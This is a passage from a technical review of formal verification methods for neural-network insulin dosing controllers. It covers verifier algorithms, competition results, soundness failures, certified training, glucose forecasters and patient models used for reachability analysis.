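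Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex put off this splitting into cases. They solve the linear conditions first, then repair any ReLU whose input and output don't match, and split only on those that need repeated repair. Each query returns a yes or no, so finding the smallest and largest possible doses takes a series of queries that narrow the bounds on each.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes the fast bounding methods exact by splitting the problem into smaller cases until their bounds are exact. In the example, it splits on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 ≥ x2, the dose is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, and linear bounds put it between 0.5 and 2.5. Where x1 ≤ x2, the dose is x1 − 1. The original ranges alone would allow x1 = 4 in this second case and therefore a dose of 3, which is a looser upper bound than before the split.

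The bound has to use the condition that defines the branch. Since x2 − x1 is never negative there, adding any positive multiple β of it can only raise the expression:

x1 − 1 ≤ x1 − 1 + β(x2 − x1).

With β = 1 the right side is x2 − 1, which is at most 2. Together, the two branches give a range of 0.5 to 2.5. β-CROWN uses this idea, searching for good values of β across thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. The tool α,β-CROWN searches over both α and β and tightens the ranges further. For smaller networks, it can also pass its ranges to an integer program.

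A verifier can split the inputs instead, for example by treating x1 from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 separately. This works well with two inputs, but with 48 readings, cutting each range in half just once gives 2^48 pieces.

| Method | Range in the example | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.5 to 3 | Yes | No | About two runs of the network |
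| Linear relaxation | 0.25 to 2.5 | Yes | No | Grows roughly with the square of depth |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes, apart from solver rounding | Yes | Exponential at worst |
| SMT solving | 0.5 to 2.5, from repeated queries | Yes, apart from solver rounding | Yes | Exponential at worst, for each query |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Exponential at worst, but runs well in parallel |

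Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative, because each one can double the number of cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Mandal and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on all of them.

### When two evaluations are enough

In the example, raising either reading never lowers the dose. A higher x1 raises it at a rate of 1 or 0.5, and a higher x2 at a rate of 0 or 0.5. The largest dose must therefore occur when both readings are as high as possible, and the smallest when both are as low as possible:

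u(4, 3) = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and u(2, 1) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Two runs of the network give the exact range of doses, even for a policy with 48 readings. The argument works for any number of inputs because raising one reading at a time can turn any allowed history into the highest one, and no step lowers the dose.

The hard part is establishing that the dose rises with every reading. A designer can guarantee this by using only nonnegative weights and activation functions that never decrease, though this limits what the network can learn. Otherwise, a verifier has to bound the network's slopes over the whole region. The region matters in the example because the formula decreases as x1 rises when x1 is between x2 and 1. The formula is negative there, though, so a pump would deliver nothing and the actual dose never falls.

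Many controllers give more insulin when glucose is rising, so their dose falls as the earlier reading rises. Changing the minus sign in the example to a plus gives such a policy. Its dose without error is 2.5 units, and its largest dose is 4.5 units, at x1 = 4 and x2 = 1. But this corner requires the sensor error to go from −10 to +10 mg/dL in five minutes, which real sensors seldom do. If the error can change by at most 5 mg/dL between readings, the largest dose falls to 3.75 units. Checking corners no longer gives the exact answer for this smaller error set, but an integer program can, because the limit on changes is a linear constraint. This limit does not affect the original policy's largest and smallest doses, because both come from a constant error.

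### How large a network the tools can handle

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers by running them on the same set of problems, on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 problems solved in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for some of the 13 tools on the main track's 3,373 problems:

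| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck is a new entry that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack, then linear relaxation, and stops, so comparing it with tools that branch shows how much branching adds. On the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

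How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on how many neurons could be either on or off within the allowed inputs, and how close the property is to failing. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest, an image classifier, though some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network with only 275 parameters and six inputs, yet PyRAT and NNV proved none of its properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every problem. In older results, Sherlock's fastest run on a network with 6,845 neurons took about three minutes, while its fastest on one with 3,822 took almost six hours.

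### Glucose networks

Networks for insulin dosing are often tiny because they have to run on small devices. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) puts its trained policy on a wearable device, and *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) concerns networks that run on a chip. The 11 Kb AIDANET network would hold fewer than 3,000 weights at four bytes each. For comparison, an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu verification problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

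ACAS Xu has only five inputs, though, and a glucose history has dozens. The safeNLP benchmark is a closer match. Its sentence classifiers have 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters, and the two leading tools solved all 1,080 of its problems within the 20 seconds allowed for each. The networks in another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from a window of sensor measurements. Seven tools solved all 62 of its problems, but in its robustness properties at most 16 inputs vary at once, whereas a calibration error affects every reading in a glucose history.

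On this evidence, current tools should be able to bound a single dose from a small feedforward network, which processes the whole history in a fixed series of layers. Recurrent networks, which take in one reading at a time and carry a set of numbers (the hidden state) from each reading to the next, are harder to bound. To verify one over 48 readings, a tool unrolls it into a chain of 48 copies. If the bounds on the hidden state are wider than necessary, the excess width carries into the next copy and can grow there. If each copy widened the range by 10%, the range after 48 copies would be about 97 times as wide.

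The common recurrent designs also multiply quantities that both depend on the readings, and they use smooth curves instead of ReLUs. The exact integer encoding doesn't apply to them, so a tool has to enclose each curve and product in approximate bounds, then split the problem repeatedly to tighten those bounds. Verifying the unrolled chain is enough if the policy starts afresh with a fixed window at every dose. If it keeps its hidden state all day, the proof also has to cover every state it might have reached before the window began. Several verifiers accept recurrent networks, but the 2026 competition's overview of its benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, so its results provide little evidence of how well the verifiers handle them.

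### When the verifier is wrong

A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs with small networks trained to violate a property at a hidden input that strong attacks fail to find. Any proof that one of these networks satisfies its property is therefore false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with a layer that averages neighboring values, and the 2023 version of Marabou did so for networks with other unusual parts. None of the tools gave a false proof for plain fully connected ReLU networks, which contained 31 hidden violations.

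That is reassuring for simple dosing networks, but the 2026 competition gives some reason for caution. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 were on safeNLP, which uses very simple networks. The count includes both invalid counterexamples and false proofs, and the results don't separate the two.

The competition can also miss false proofs. It usually has no independent way to know the right answer, so it accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one benchmark of image networks, a tool called ACT claimed proofs of all 200 properties and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's developers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that it might not reveal unsound tools. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the network and declares a property true if the samples look safe. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet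 it received credit for 204 of them.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Most tools give no comparable evidence for a proof, although the organizers want to require it eventually. Until then, a certifier could run two tools that share as little code as possible and treat any disagreement as a failure.

A correct proof about a network can fail to hold on the device that runs it, because verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while the device rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the two large numbers are cancelled first. They hid such sums in an image classifier as triggers, and one version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Every verifier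 they tested missed some of these triggers.

These networks were built to deceive, and in an ordinary dosing network rounding should change the dose very little. Some counterexamples found in the 2025 competition held on one machine and failed on another, but they lie right at the edge of the property, and a small margin below the dose limit would cover them. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation covers the deployed network if it follows the device's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This is easier for a pump maker, because it controls the processor.

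### Training for tighter bounds

How tight the bounds are depends on how a network computes its dose as well as on the dose itself. For readings of at least 130 mg/dL, the example policy is equal to

u = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·min(x1, x2) − 1.

Interval propagation on this version gives the exact range, 0.5 to 2.5, without branching. Both versions give the same doses, but this one has no terms that need to cancel.

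Certified training pushes a network toward forms like this. At each training step, a program computes bounds on the outputs for all inputs within the error bound, and it adds the worst case to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss.

For a dosing network, the worst-case loss could be the largest amount by which the upper bound exceeds a safe dose. A larger κ makes the bounds easier to prove but usually makes the network perform worse. Interval propagation is the usual way to compute the bounds because it is fast enough to repeat millions of times. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can use more flexible shapes instead of intervals when training networks.

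A 2026 competition benchmark of image classifiers that Kaulen trained this way shows the loss of accuracy. One network classified 83.54% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. For a network trained for changes four times as large, the corresponding figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Across 60,000 verification tasks on six such networks, about 5% were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, so certified training doesn't remove the need for exact methods.

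A similar trade-off applies to insulin policies, because the easiest way to narrow the range of doses is to make the policy respond less to the readings. Anyone using certified training therefore needs to check how well the policy still corrects high glucose.

A simpler measure is to make the network smaller. To get a spacecraft controller they could verify, Mandal and colleagues cut its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20 and replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs. That leaves at most 2^40 combinations of active and inactive neurons, compared with 2^512 for ReLU layers of the original size. They found that 20 neurons per layer gave a good balance between verification time and what the controller could learn.

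### A bounded dose is not bounded glucose

The range of 0.5 to 2.5 units applies to one pair of readings. A patient's history of readings changes every five minutes, so a certificate needs bounds that hold over a region of histories. Those bounds are wider and take longer to compute.

Even an exact bound on each dose for every history would not capture the combined effect of successive doses. Suppose true glucose stays at 150 mg/dL while the sensor reads 160. The example policy then gives 3 units at each step instead of 2. After 75 minutes it has delivered 15 extra units, the dose for a large meal. The bound on each dose is the same whether the patient has just eaten a large unannounced meal and might need that insulin, or hasn't eaten and could die from it.

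Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, faced this problem with a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. They note that network verifiers ignore how a drug moves through the body over time. They used the verifier Marabou only to check that each dose meets a condition, and used equations for the drug's concentration in the blood to prove separately that meeting the condition prevents an overdose.

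## Checking controllers that rely on a learned glucose forecast

When a network forecasts glucose and an optimizer picks the dose, a proof about the dose has to cover both. The forecast must also respond correctly to insulin, because the optimizer compares doses by the glucose forecast for each.

### Quantile networks and an optimizer

*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) describes a controller whose networks forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead from the past three hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals. Insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the bloodstream, so a shorter forecast would barely depend on the dose. When the researchers tried a five-minute forecast, the networks learned to repeat the latest reading.

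Each network has two hidden layers of eight ReLUs. Some neurons in the first layer receive only glucose readings and the others only insulin doses, imitating physiological models that treat glucose and insulin transport separately.

Each patient gets three networks. One forecasts mean glucose, and the other two forecast quantiles, which are levels that glucose should stay below (or above) in a chosen share of cases. For a 95% upper quantile, let d be actual glucose minus the forecast. Training minimizes the average of

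max(0.95·d, −0.05·d).

A value above the forecast is penalized 19 times as heavily per mg/dL as a value below it, so the average penalty is smallest when 5% of values lie above the forecast. For the lower quantile, the researchers settled for 80% because their 95% network was too inaccurate. Glucose should therefore fall below the lower estimate, which guards against hypoglycemia, one time in five.

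As in standard MPC, the optimizer plans a new schedule of doses at each reading. At the end of the schedule, the mean forecast must be within 40 mg/dL of a 140 mg/dL target, the lower estimate must be at least 70, and the upper estimate must be at most 210. Among schedules that meet these limits and the caps on insulin, the optimizer picks the one whose mean forecast ends closest to the target. The big-M encoding represents the networks in the optimization problem, so a mixed-integer solver can find the best schedule. If no schedule meets all the limits, the controller first drops the limit on the upper estimate, then the band around the mean. If there is still no valid schedule, it gives the basal rate or no insulin.

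The clinical data covered 40 nights from each of 17 patients, but two were excluded because their networks never became accurate enough. In simulation, a second network trained on the same nights stood in for each patient. The researchers also simulated six virtual patients, giving them large meals without announcing them to the controller. Over 2,580 simulations, they report about 73% time in range and hypoglycemia in about 2% of runs. Time in range was 68.9% for the clinical group and 93% for the virtual group. Weighted by number of simulations, these figures average 79%, and the paper does not explain why its overall figure is about 73%. The clinical result is also weak evidence about real patients, since a stand-in trained on the same nights may share the controller's errors.

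### Why a quantile is not a worst-case bound

Even with perfect quantile networks, glucose would rise above the upper estimate about 14 times in a day's 288 forecasts and fall below the lower one about 58 times, with no limit on how far. These rates are averages over histories like those in the training data, so a network could be right on every quiet night, wrong in every emergency, and still have the correct average. Dutta and colleagues discarded nights on which a patient became hypoglycemic and took sugar, so the lower network was trained on data missing many of the lows it was supposed to predict.

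To forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead, the controller feeds its mean forecasts back into the networks as if they were readings, so the lower estimate at 60 minutes allows for uncertainty in the second half hour but not in the first. All three networks also use the sensor readings, so a reading that is too high can raise the lower estimate along with the mean.

In *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas*, Sonzogni, Manzano and colleagues (2024) adapted a worst-case method that narrows the range of glucose the controller may plan for, to leave room for forecast errors. The margin in that method depends on the largest error found in validation, but they judged extreme errors very unlikely and used the 90th percentile instead, which was 8 to 15 mg/dL depending on the virtual patient. They also let the optimizer exceed the glucose limits when it has no other solution.

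They wanted smaller margins because their formula's margins grow too quickly. For one virtual adult, the margins are about 10, 50 and 293 mg/dL for the first three five-minute steps, even starting from the 90th percentile. The controller's widest allowed range is 55 to 300 mg/dL, so a plan that looked three steps ahead would have no allowed glucose values left.

Conformal prediction gives better-founded quantiles. It sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data, so that the interval contains the true value in a chosen share of cases. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds network verification to preserve that share when someone perturbs the inputs within a bound. Applied to glucose forecasts, this could ensure that a 95% interval still contains the true value in 95% of cases under bounded sensor error. The guarantee would still hold only on average, and the remaining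 5% could include the dangerous cases.

### Proving that insulin never raises the forecast

People usually take insulin before meals, and their glucose rises afterwards. A network that receives doses but no meal records can learn from this that insulin raises glucose. An optimizer using its forecasts might then give insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low.

*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) checks for this error by requiring that raising a past insulin dose, with all other inputs equal, never raises the forecast. The networks it checks take 30 minutes of history (seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses) and forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. M1 is an ordinary network with two layers of eight neurons. M2 has the split first layer of the 2018 controller, and M3 adds limits on the signs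 of M2's weights.

To check a network F, the researchers place two copies of it side by side. The copies share every input except one dose, which is larger by ε in the second copy, where ε is between 0 and 0.1 units. The output of the combined network is

z = F(history with the larger dose) − F(original history).

A mixed-integer solver finds the largest possible z. If this maximum is zero or less, no such increase can raise the forecast. The shared inputs are essential because bounding the two copies separately would ignore that both describe the same patient at the same moment, and the resulting bounds on their difference would be far too wide.

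The check allowed glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL between steps. The tested dose could be up to 5 units, and the other six doses could be up to 0.1 units each.

| Forecaster | Typical error (root mean square, mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| M2 | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| M3 | 46 | 61% | No, proved |
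| Repeating the latest reading | 56 | 58% | No, because it ignores insulin |

M2 was the worst. An extra 0.1 units of insulin given 15 minutes earlier could raise its forecast by about 25 mg/dL, or 250 mg/dL per unit.

M3 satisfies the requirement because its weights from doses to the first layer are never positive and its later weights are never negative. A larger dose can only lower the outputs of the first-layer neurons it reaches, and the later layers can only pass that decrease on. During training, the program sets any weight that takes the wrong sign to zero.

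The solver's first counterexample for M2 had readings that went from 176 to 151, back to 176 and down to 151 again in 15 minutes, which hardly ever happens in a patient. The researchers therefore repeated the check with 10,800 histories recorded from patients. They fixed the seven readings in each, let the doses vary, and solved a separate integer program for every history. The violations were almost as large as before. One of them had these inputs:

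| Minutes before now | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 |
| Original doses (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changed doses (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The latest reading is dangerously low, yet M2 forecasts 181.4 mg/dL in an hour. With 0.1 units more insulin, it forecasts a higher value, 207.7 mg/dL. The first check did not cover this history because the final drop, 29 mg/dL in five minutes, is faster than that check allowed. The drop may also be a sensor fault, which pressure on the sensor can cause. Histories like this matter most for a certificate about sensor error, and few of them appear in training data.

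M1 and M2 generally had larger violations for readings below 180 mg/dL than for readings above it. Only 6% of the training readings were below 70 mg/dL. High readings are also more often followed by a correction dose without food, which gives the network examples of insulin's real effect.

Checking M1 and M2 on recorded histories cannot rule out other violations on unrecorded ones, whereas M3's proof covers every history. M3's constraints barely reduced its accuracy, but they had little room to, since all three networks were only modestly better than repeating the latest reading.

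The proof does not cover sensor error, because both copies receive the same readings. M3 could still change its forecast sharply when a reading is wrong. A network that ignores insulin would also pass, so a useful requirement must specify a minimum effect of insulin as well as the direction of that effect.

### Newer predictors

Low forecast error is a poor guide to whether a predictor is fit for dosing. Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, compared a recurrent network with the rule-based forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin system. The network's error at 30 minutes was 11.6 mg/dL and Loop's was 18.5 mg/dL. But when the same planning algorithm used each forecaster to choose meal doses for virtual adults, their glucose was in range 77% of the time with the network and 86% with Loop. The network sometimes predicted that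 insulin would raise glucose, while Loop models the effects of insulin and carbohydrates separately.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, found this reversal in most of the forecasters they tested. They simulated each virtual patient twice, with the same history and meals but different insulin plans, and compared the resulting difference in glucose with the forecast difference. When basal insulin changed, six of seven models predicted the right direction in only 5 to 10% of cases. The seventh cannot respond to insulin at all. The training data came from a simulated controller that gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so higher doses were associated with higher glucose later. The models responded better to boluses, but one that got the direction right in 86% of bolus cases picked the best available dose in only 6% of episodes.

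One remedy is to build physiology into the network. However, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) found in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* that such hybrids can stop predicting treatment effects correctly as their learned parts become more flexible. They added a penalty for ranking treatments in the wrong order. They considered networks with a built-in direction of effect too restrictive, but M3's accuracy gives some reason to doubt this, at least for small networks.

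In *Interventional Flow Matching*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) penalize a model during training when its local response to insulin has the wrong sign or an implausible size. On virtual patients, a strict score for correct direction rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but forecast error at two hours also rose, from 18.3 to 24.9 mg/dL. They state that the penalty does not guarantee a correct response for every history and plan.

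In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) train a network to match both the data and a four-parameter physiological model. *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling* (2025) also puts physiological constraints into the training loss. When Zhang and colleagues added a correction bolus at high glucose, their network's forecast fell or stayed the same in 85% of cases, compared with 11% and 1% for two standard recurrent networks. The physiological model by itself passed every test because its equation fixes the sign of insulin's effect, but its forecasts were less accurate.

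These are real improvements, but training penalties and tests do not prove anything about untested histories, whereas the sign constraints in M3 guarantee the one property they cover on those histories too.

### Bounding the forecast when readings are wrong

The paired construction can also measure sensitivity to sensor error. Both copies now receive the same doses, but one receives correct readings y and the other y + e, where e is any error in the error set. A verifier then finds the largest and smallest values of

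F(y + e) − F(y).

The result depends heavily on the error set. Consider a simple forecaster that extends the latest trend for 30 minutes:

forecast = y0 + 6(y0 − y1) = 7·y0 − 6·y1,

where y0 is the latest reading and y1 the one before. If each reading can be off by 10 mg/dL independently, the forecast can be off by 70 + 60 = 130. If the error is the same in both readings, the forecast is off by only 10. If the error is at most 10 and can change by at most 2 between readings, the forecast can be off by 10 + 12 = 22.

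The forecast rises with y0 and falls with y1. One could constrain a network's weights so that its forecast rises with every reading, as M3's falls with every dose. When each reading has its own interval, two runs would then give the exact range of the forecast, one with every reading at its lowest value and one with every reading at its highest. But such a network could not extend a trend as this forecast does, because that requires a negative weight on an earlier reading.

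General verification tools should be able to check a small network without this constraint. The 2018 networks have 16 ReLUs each, so one copy has at most 2^16 = 65,536 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and many of these will be impossible within a narrow error bound. A planning horizon of several steps needs more copies of the network, and errors in early forecasts feed into later ones.

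Dutta and colleagues saw signs of this in about a third of the simulations with clinical patients, where forecast glucose began to swing by more than 20 mg/dL every five minutes and the swings grew. When the starting glucose history contained a sudden jump of at least 20 mg/dL, probably from sensor calibration, such swings followed in 73% of cases. The swings took at least 135 minutes to appear, so the researchers expect frequent updates with new readings to prevent them. This may work for a single jump, but new readings would not remove a persistent sensor error.

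Bounding this shift still doesn't bound the patient's future glucose. The total forecast error is

G(t + 30) − F(y + e) = [G(t + 30) − F(y)] + [F(y) − F(y + e)].

Network verification bounds the second bracket but not the first, which is the error the network makes even when the readings are correct. That error depends on the patient, later meals and many other factors. Test data give its typical size but cannot establish a maximum, so a proof has to assume a limit on it or replace the real patient with a model of the patient.

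### From a small forecast error to a large change in dose

The optimizer can amplify a forecast error even if its code is correct. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers all three forecasts of the 2018 controller by 40 mg/dL, and without insulin the upper estimate is 290, the mean 200 and the lower estimate 150. Keeping the upper estimate at or below 210 takes at least 2 units, and keeping the lower one at or above 70 allows at most 2, so the controller gives 2 units. If the upper estimate were 291, no dose would meet both limits. The controller would drop the upper limit and give 1.5 units, which would bring the mean to 140. A sensor error that moves the upper estimate from 291 to 290 raises the dose by a third.

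Larger jumps can occur when two very different doses score almost equally. Suppose the target is 140 and a faulty network forecasts 140.5 with no insulin, 141 with 3 units and higher values for every dose in between. The optimizer chooses no insulin. If a sensor error raises the forecast for no insulin to 141.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the optimizer chooses 3 units.

A forecast that falls steadily as the dose rises cannot have two separate best doses like these, so a proof like M3's helps here too. But M3's forecast may still be flat over a range of doses, which would then all score the same. The 2018 controller also scores a schedule only by its final forecast, so giving insulin now and giving it ten minutes later may score almost equally. A tiny error could then determine whether the next dose is given.

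Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that predictive control frequently produces a discontinuous rule for choosing actions. In *Hybrid MPC*, Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues study controllers that steer around an obstacle or toward one of several separate targets. As the time between decisions shrinks toward zero, so does the measurement noise such a controller can tolerate. They propose two changes that make predictive control more robust to noise.

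Even without jumps, a forecast that responds weakly to insulin makes the dose very sensitive to forecast error. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 2-unit correction lowered their network's median one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. An optimizer that relied on this response would add about 5 units to offset a forecast that was 10 mg/dL too high, unless a dose limit stopped it. Zhang and colleagues propose the network for early warnings, where this sensitivity matters less.

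A certifier can bound the optimizer's choice without analyzing how it searches. Let J(u) be the score of dose u with correct readings, where lower is better, and J* the best score. If sensor error changes the score of every dose by at most ε, any dose that the optimizer then picks satisfies

J(u) ≤ J* + 2ε.

Forecast error may make the chosen dose look better by ε and the truly best dose look worse by ε. Suppose the score is the distance of the forecast from 140 mg/dL, each unit lowers the forecast by 40 mg/dL, and the forecast can be off by 10 mg/dL. If the best dose is 1.5 units, the controller could choose any dose from 1 to 2 units. With the weak response in the previous example, it could choose a dose about 10 units above the best one, and the pump's limit would probably be the only useful bound.

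The formula assumes that the same doses are allowed with and without the error. In the 2018 controller, the quantile limits depend on the readings, so a proof has to cover every set of limits that the error could produce, including the fallback to no insulin.

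## Bounding glucose over time in the loop of network and patient

A proof that turns bounds on doses into bounds on glucose requires a patient model. It must also track the patient and controller together from one dose to the next, under every allowed sensor error.

### Patient models

Bergman's minimal model is the smallest one in common use. As Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019), in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, recount, Richard Bergman proposed it in 1979, using frequent blood measurements in dogs after a glucose injection. A common version for type 1 diabetes is

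dG/dt = −p1·(G − Gb) − X·G + m(t)

dX/dt = −p2·X + p3·(I − Ib)

dI/dt = −n·I + u(t)/V.

G is glucose, I is insulin in the blood, and X is the effect of that insulin, which builds up and fades more slowly than the insulin itself. The pump infuses insulin at rate u into a volume V, and food adds glucose at rate m. Gb and Ib are the resting levels of glucose and insulin. The constants p1, p2, p3 and n differ between patients, and patients with a larger p3 are more sensitive to insulin.

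In these equations insulin enters the blood at once. Insulin from a pump first has to leave the tissue under the skin, so a proof that used this version would assume a faster response than patients have. Modelers usually add two compartments in series,

dS1/dt = u − S1/τ and dS2/dt = (S1 − S2)/τ,

and put S2/τ in place of u in the third equation. The flow into the blood then peaks τ minutes after a bolus, and the model has five variables instead of three.

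Hovorka's model is larger. In it, insulin separately affects how glucose moves into tissue, how tissue uses glucose and how the liver releases it. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan count 11 variables in Hovorka's model and 10 in the Dalla Man model, the basis of the UVA/Padova simulator (*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, 2017).

The Dalla Man model also has nearly 40 parameters for each patient. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (2018), Kushner, Bortz and colleagues point out that records of glucose and insulin do not determine these parameters uniquely. Two parameter sets could fit the same patient's records equally well but predict different responses to an unusual sequence of doses, so a certificate for that patient should cover both.

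More realistic models are harder to prove things about, because the computation grows with the number of variables and with how nonlinear the equations are. To make the Dalla Man model usable, Chen and colleagues replaced the hyperbolic tangents in its digestion equations with a curve made of quadratic pieces and scaled by the size of the meal. They report that the curve stays within about 0.03 of the original per gram of carbohydrate and call the difference tiny, but the curve peaks at only about 0.10 per gram, so the difference could be nearly 30% of the peak. Their proof does not apply to the original equations, because they did not include this difference in the model as an uncertainty.

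Their version also leaves out glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose), prolonged fasting and exercise. Leaving out glucagon probably makes the model overestimate the risk of low glucose, while leaving out exercise makes it underestimate that risk.

### Ranges of patients and meals

To cover a range of patients, one can treat an uncertain parameter as an extra variable that never changes. For insulin sensitivity, this means adding the equation dp3/dt = 0 and letting p3 start anywhere in an interval. Doing this for all the parameters of the Dalla Man model would raise the number of variables from 10 to about 50. The alternative is to divide the parameter ranges into small boxes and run a separate proof for each, but dividing the ranges of just three parameters into ten pieces each already requires 1,000 proofs.

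An unknown meal size can be treated the same way, as another constant with a range. An unknown mealtime is harder to handle, because it shifts the glucose curve in time instead of scaling it. One can divide the possible mealtimes into intervals and run a proof for each, or let m(t) take any value up to a maximum at every moment. The second option is simpler, but the proof must then also cover a patient who eats continuously all night.

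When the minimal model is run on a given series of doses, adding insulin never raises later glucose, and adding food never lowers it. If doses and meals each have a known range, two simulations therefore give the exact range of glucose. The largest doses with the smallest meals give the lowest values, and the smallest doses with the largest meals give the highest.

This shortcut fails in the loop, because a controller does not give its largest dose when glucose is low. *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a 2021 survey, notes that some methods still assume the network can produce its extreme outputs at every state. The resulting bounds are sound but loose. RL4BG's largest dose is about a meal bolus, so the bounds would have to cover a patient who receives that much insulin every five minutes.

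### Reachability step by step

Reachability analysis avoids this by bounding the dose again at each step, for the glucose levels possible at that time. One step of the computation goes as follows:

1. Take the set of states that patient and controller could be in. At the start this might be glucose from 120 to 160 mg/dL, a range of insulin already delivered, and the readings in the controller's memory.
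2. Add the sensor error to get every possible reading.
3. Bound the dose over those readings with a network verifier.
4. Bound the patient's response to every such dose over the next five minutes, and check that glucose stays above the floor throughout, since it could dip between readings.
5. Use the set of states at the end of the five minutes as the start of the next step.

If every step passes the check, the property holds up to the horizon. A step may fail because the danger is real or only because the computed set is too wide.

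The sets become too wide partly because of their shape. Suppose patients with higher glucose always have more insulin in the blood, because the controller gave them more. A box with separate ranges for glucose and insulin also includes a patient with the lowest glucose and the most insulin, which is the most dangerous state in the box. No run leads to that state, but the next step of the calculation has to include it. Drawing a new box at every step adds more such states. This is called the wrapping effect.

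Taylor models reduce the problem by keeping track of where each state came from. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a small interval that contains everything the polynomial misses. Let starting glucose be 140 + 20s, where s can be anything from −1 to 1, and suppose glucose moves toward 100 by 1% of the remaining distance per minute. After five minutes, a second-order Taylor model gives

138.05 + 19.025·s, with a remainder between −0.002 and 0.

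An interval would record only that glucose is between about 119 and 157. The Taylor model also keeps how the result depends on the starting value, so if insulin also depends on s, the next step does not combine the lowest glucose with the most insulin.

Controllers that switch between modes are also hard to analyze, because when a set of possible readings straddles a threshold, the analysis has to follow both modes. If this happened at each of 144 steps, there would be 2^144 branches. The algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) limits the number of sets it keeps at each step by merging some of them, but a merged set contains states that were in neither of the originals.

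### How sensor error builds up

A loop with one variable is enough to show how much depends on the method. Let d be how far true glucose is from the target, and suppose the controller corrects a tenth of the deviation it reads at each step:

d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1·(d(k) + e(k)) = 0.9·d(k) − 0.1·e(k).

If the error and the current deviation are both at most b, the next deviation is at most 0.9b + 0.1b = b. Glucose that starts within b of the target therefore stays within b of it forever. A constant error of size b eventually pushes it arbitrarily close to that limit.

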